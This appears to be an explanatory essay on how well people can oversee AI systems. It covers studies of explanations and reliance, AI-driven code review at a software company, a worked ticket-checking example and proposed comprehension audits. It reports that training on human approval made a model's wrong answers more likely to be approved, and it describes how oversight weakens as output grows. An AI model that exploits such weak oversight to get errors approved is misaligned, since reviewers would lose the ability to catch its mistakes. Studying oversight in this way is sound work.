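Showing overseers how a machine reached each result might help them see where it could fail. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), using experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of flats in New York with help from a simple model. Some saw how the model calculated a price from features such as the number of bathrooms, and others saw only its estimate.

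Someone who can predict a model's output may still miss its mistakes. People who could see the workings of a model with just two features were better at predicting its output. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing when it was badly wrong, for instance about a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had distracted them from how strange the flat was.

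That experiment used small formulas, whereas a chatbot gives its explanations in fluent sentences. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with the help of a language model. People relied more on the model's answers when they came with explanations, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. A source gives people something to check, and a contradiction suggests that the answer may be wrong.

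Training can make a model harder to oversee. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training a model on human approval did not make it better at answering difficult questions, but people who had only a few minutes to check its answers became more likely to approve wrong ones.

Two experiments from 2026 fit this pattern. GPT-4's explanations made Hong and Roth's volunteers more confident but hardly more accurate. In the puzzle games, a precise description of the piece GPT-4.1 had placed helped people catch its wrong moves, even though the description didn't include reasons for the moves. It seems to have helped because people could compare it with what they had asked for.

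Overseers who use the machine may also lose the skills they need to oversee it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading code and finding faults in it, and on average they did not save a significant amount of time. These experiments tested people who were learning something new, so experts who already know a library may be less affected. As a possible protection, Sterz and colleagues suggest having overseers form their own opinion of a case before they see the machine's.

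### 802 developers and twice as much code

Software companies are now learning on a large scale what happens when machines produce more than people can check. Programmers usually submit a change to a program as a "pull request", which a colleague reads before the change becomes part of the product. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers and almost 200,000 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

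The company reached its target after ten months. By then it labelled about 90 per cent of changes as written by AI. Each reviewer handled about twice as many changes as before, and the changes were larger. Automated reviewers soon reviewed more changes than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet the share of changes the company later had to undo stayed flat, as did the number of fixes.

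This could mean that the human reviewers had not been adding much, or that automated review is a good substitute. But a company undoes a change only after somebody notices a fault, and people who read less code may notice fewer faults. Some faults take longer to appear than the study lasted. Reviewing is also one of the ways programmers learn how the rest of the product works, which these figures don't measure. The company was an unusually favourable case, with generous access to AI tools.

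Programmers disagree sharply about whether people should review code written by AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the company StrongDM gives its software agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Others insist that people must "own the merge button", which adds a change to the product. Someone who presses that button without understanding the change has power over the product but very little insight into it. A researcher quoted by Bodkin and colleagues says that people at OpenAI now have "no choice" but to ask one copy of a model to read what another has written.

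### 1,000 tickets and 20 errors

An invented example shows what different kinds of understanding could do for a reviewer. Suppose the booking company employs someone to check its agent's purchases before the money leaves the customer's account. Out of 1,000 tickets, 20 are wrong. She catches 70 per cent of the wrong ones and mistakenly flags 5 per cent of the good ones:

- She catches 0.70 × 20 = 14 errors and misses 6.
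- She wrongly flags 0.05 × 980 = 49 good tickets.
- She therefore raises 63 flags, of which 14, or 22 per cent, are real errors.

She has reduced the errors that reach customers from 20 to 6, but more than three quarters of her flags are false alarms. She wrongly flags only 5 per cent of the good tickets, but there are so many more good tickets than bad ones that these false alarms outnumber the errors she catches.

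Predictive understanding would mainly raise the share of errors she catches. If she learns that the agent often picks the wrong day for trains that arrive after midnight, she can check those tickets more closely. People can learn such patterns without seeing any code, as they did with the ranked feeds. If she then catches 90 per cent of the errors, she misses only 2.

Communicative understanding would mainly reduce the false alarms. A ticket with three changes looks wrong to a reviewer who doesn't know that the customer enjoys slow trains. If the agent had asked the customer, and its record of the exchange were reliable, the reviewer might wrongly flag only 1 per cent of the good tickets, or about 10. Asking could also prevent some of the 20 errors, because whether the Lyon ticket was an error depends on what the traveller wanted.

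Operational understanding would mainly reduce the number of errors. Engineers might, for example, trace 10 of 20 errors to a single cause and remove it. That is realistic for a fault in ordinary code, but recent interpretability research offers only partial help with a trained model.

| | Errors | Flags | Real errors among them | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 63 | 14 | 6 |
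| She catches 90% of errors | 20 | 67 | 18 | 2 |
| She wrongly flags only 1% | 20 | about 24 | 14 | 6 |
| Engineers remove half the errors | 10 | about 57 | 7 | 3 |

In the last row, the agent has improved, but only one flag in eight is real, so the reviewer spends even more of her time on false alarms. Sterz and colleagues point out that automation bias is especially likely with machines that usually work well, because it then makes sense for people to turn their attention to other things. If her catch rate fell from 70 to 40 per cent, she would miss 6 of the 10 remaining errors, the same number as before the agent improved.

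No kind of understanding will help her catch errors in tickets she doesn't check. If the company doubles its sales to 2,000 tickets with 40 errors, and she still has time to check only 1,000 chosen at random, she can expect to catch 14 errors and miss 26. She would do better to check the risky tickets, if she can identify them.

### Examining the overseers

Companies could measure a reviewer's catch rate by slipping known errors into the work she checks. It is harder to tell whether the people in charge of a large project still understand it. Bodkin and colleagues propose that AI companies let independent auditors test this. The auditors would pick a piece of research, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. If nobody on the team could explain an important aspect, work on it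 would stop until somebody could. After repeated failures, the team would lose its permission to release anything.

The team would need to thoroughly understand how it had designed the work and what the code does. But the auditors would not expect anyone to explain the inner workings of a trained model beyond what the industry generally understands. So even a proposal that would halt research for lack of understanding allows for the fact that nobody fully understands the models themselves.

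Nobody has yet shown that such audits would make AI research safer. Zhu and colleagues warn that any test of understanding may reward people for rehearsing their answers. An auditor could make that harder by changing something in the experiment, asking the team to predict the result, and then running it.
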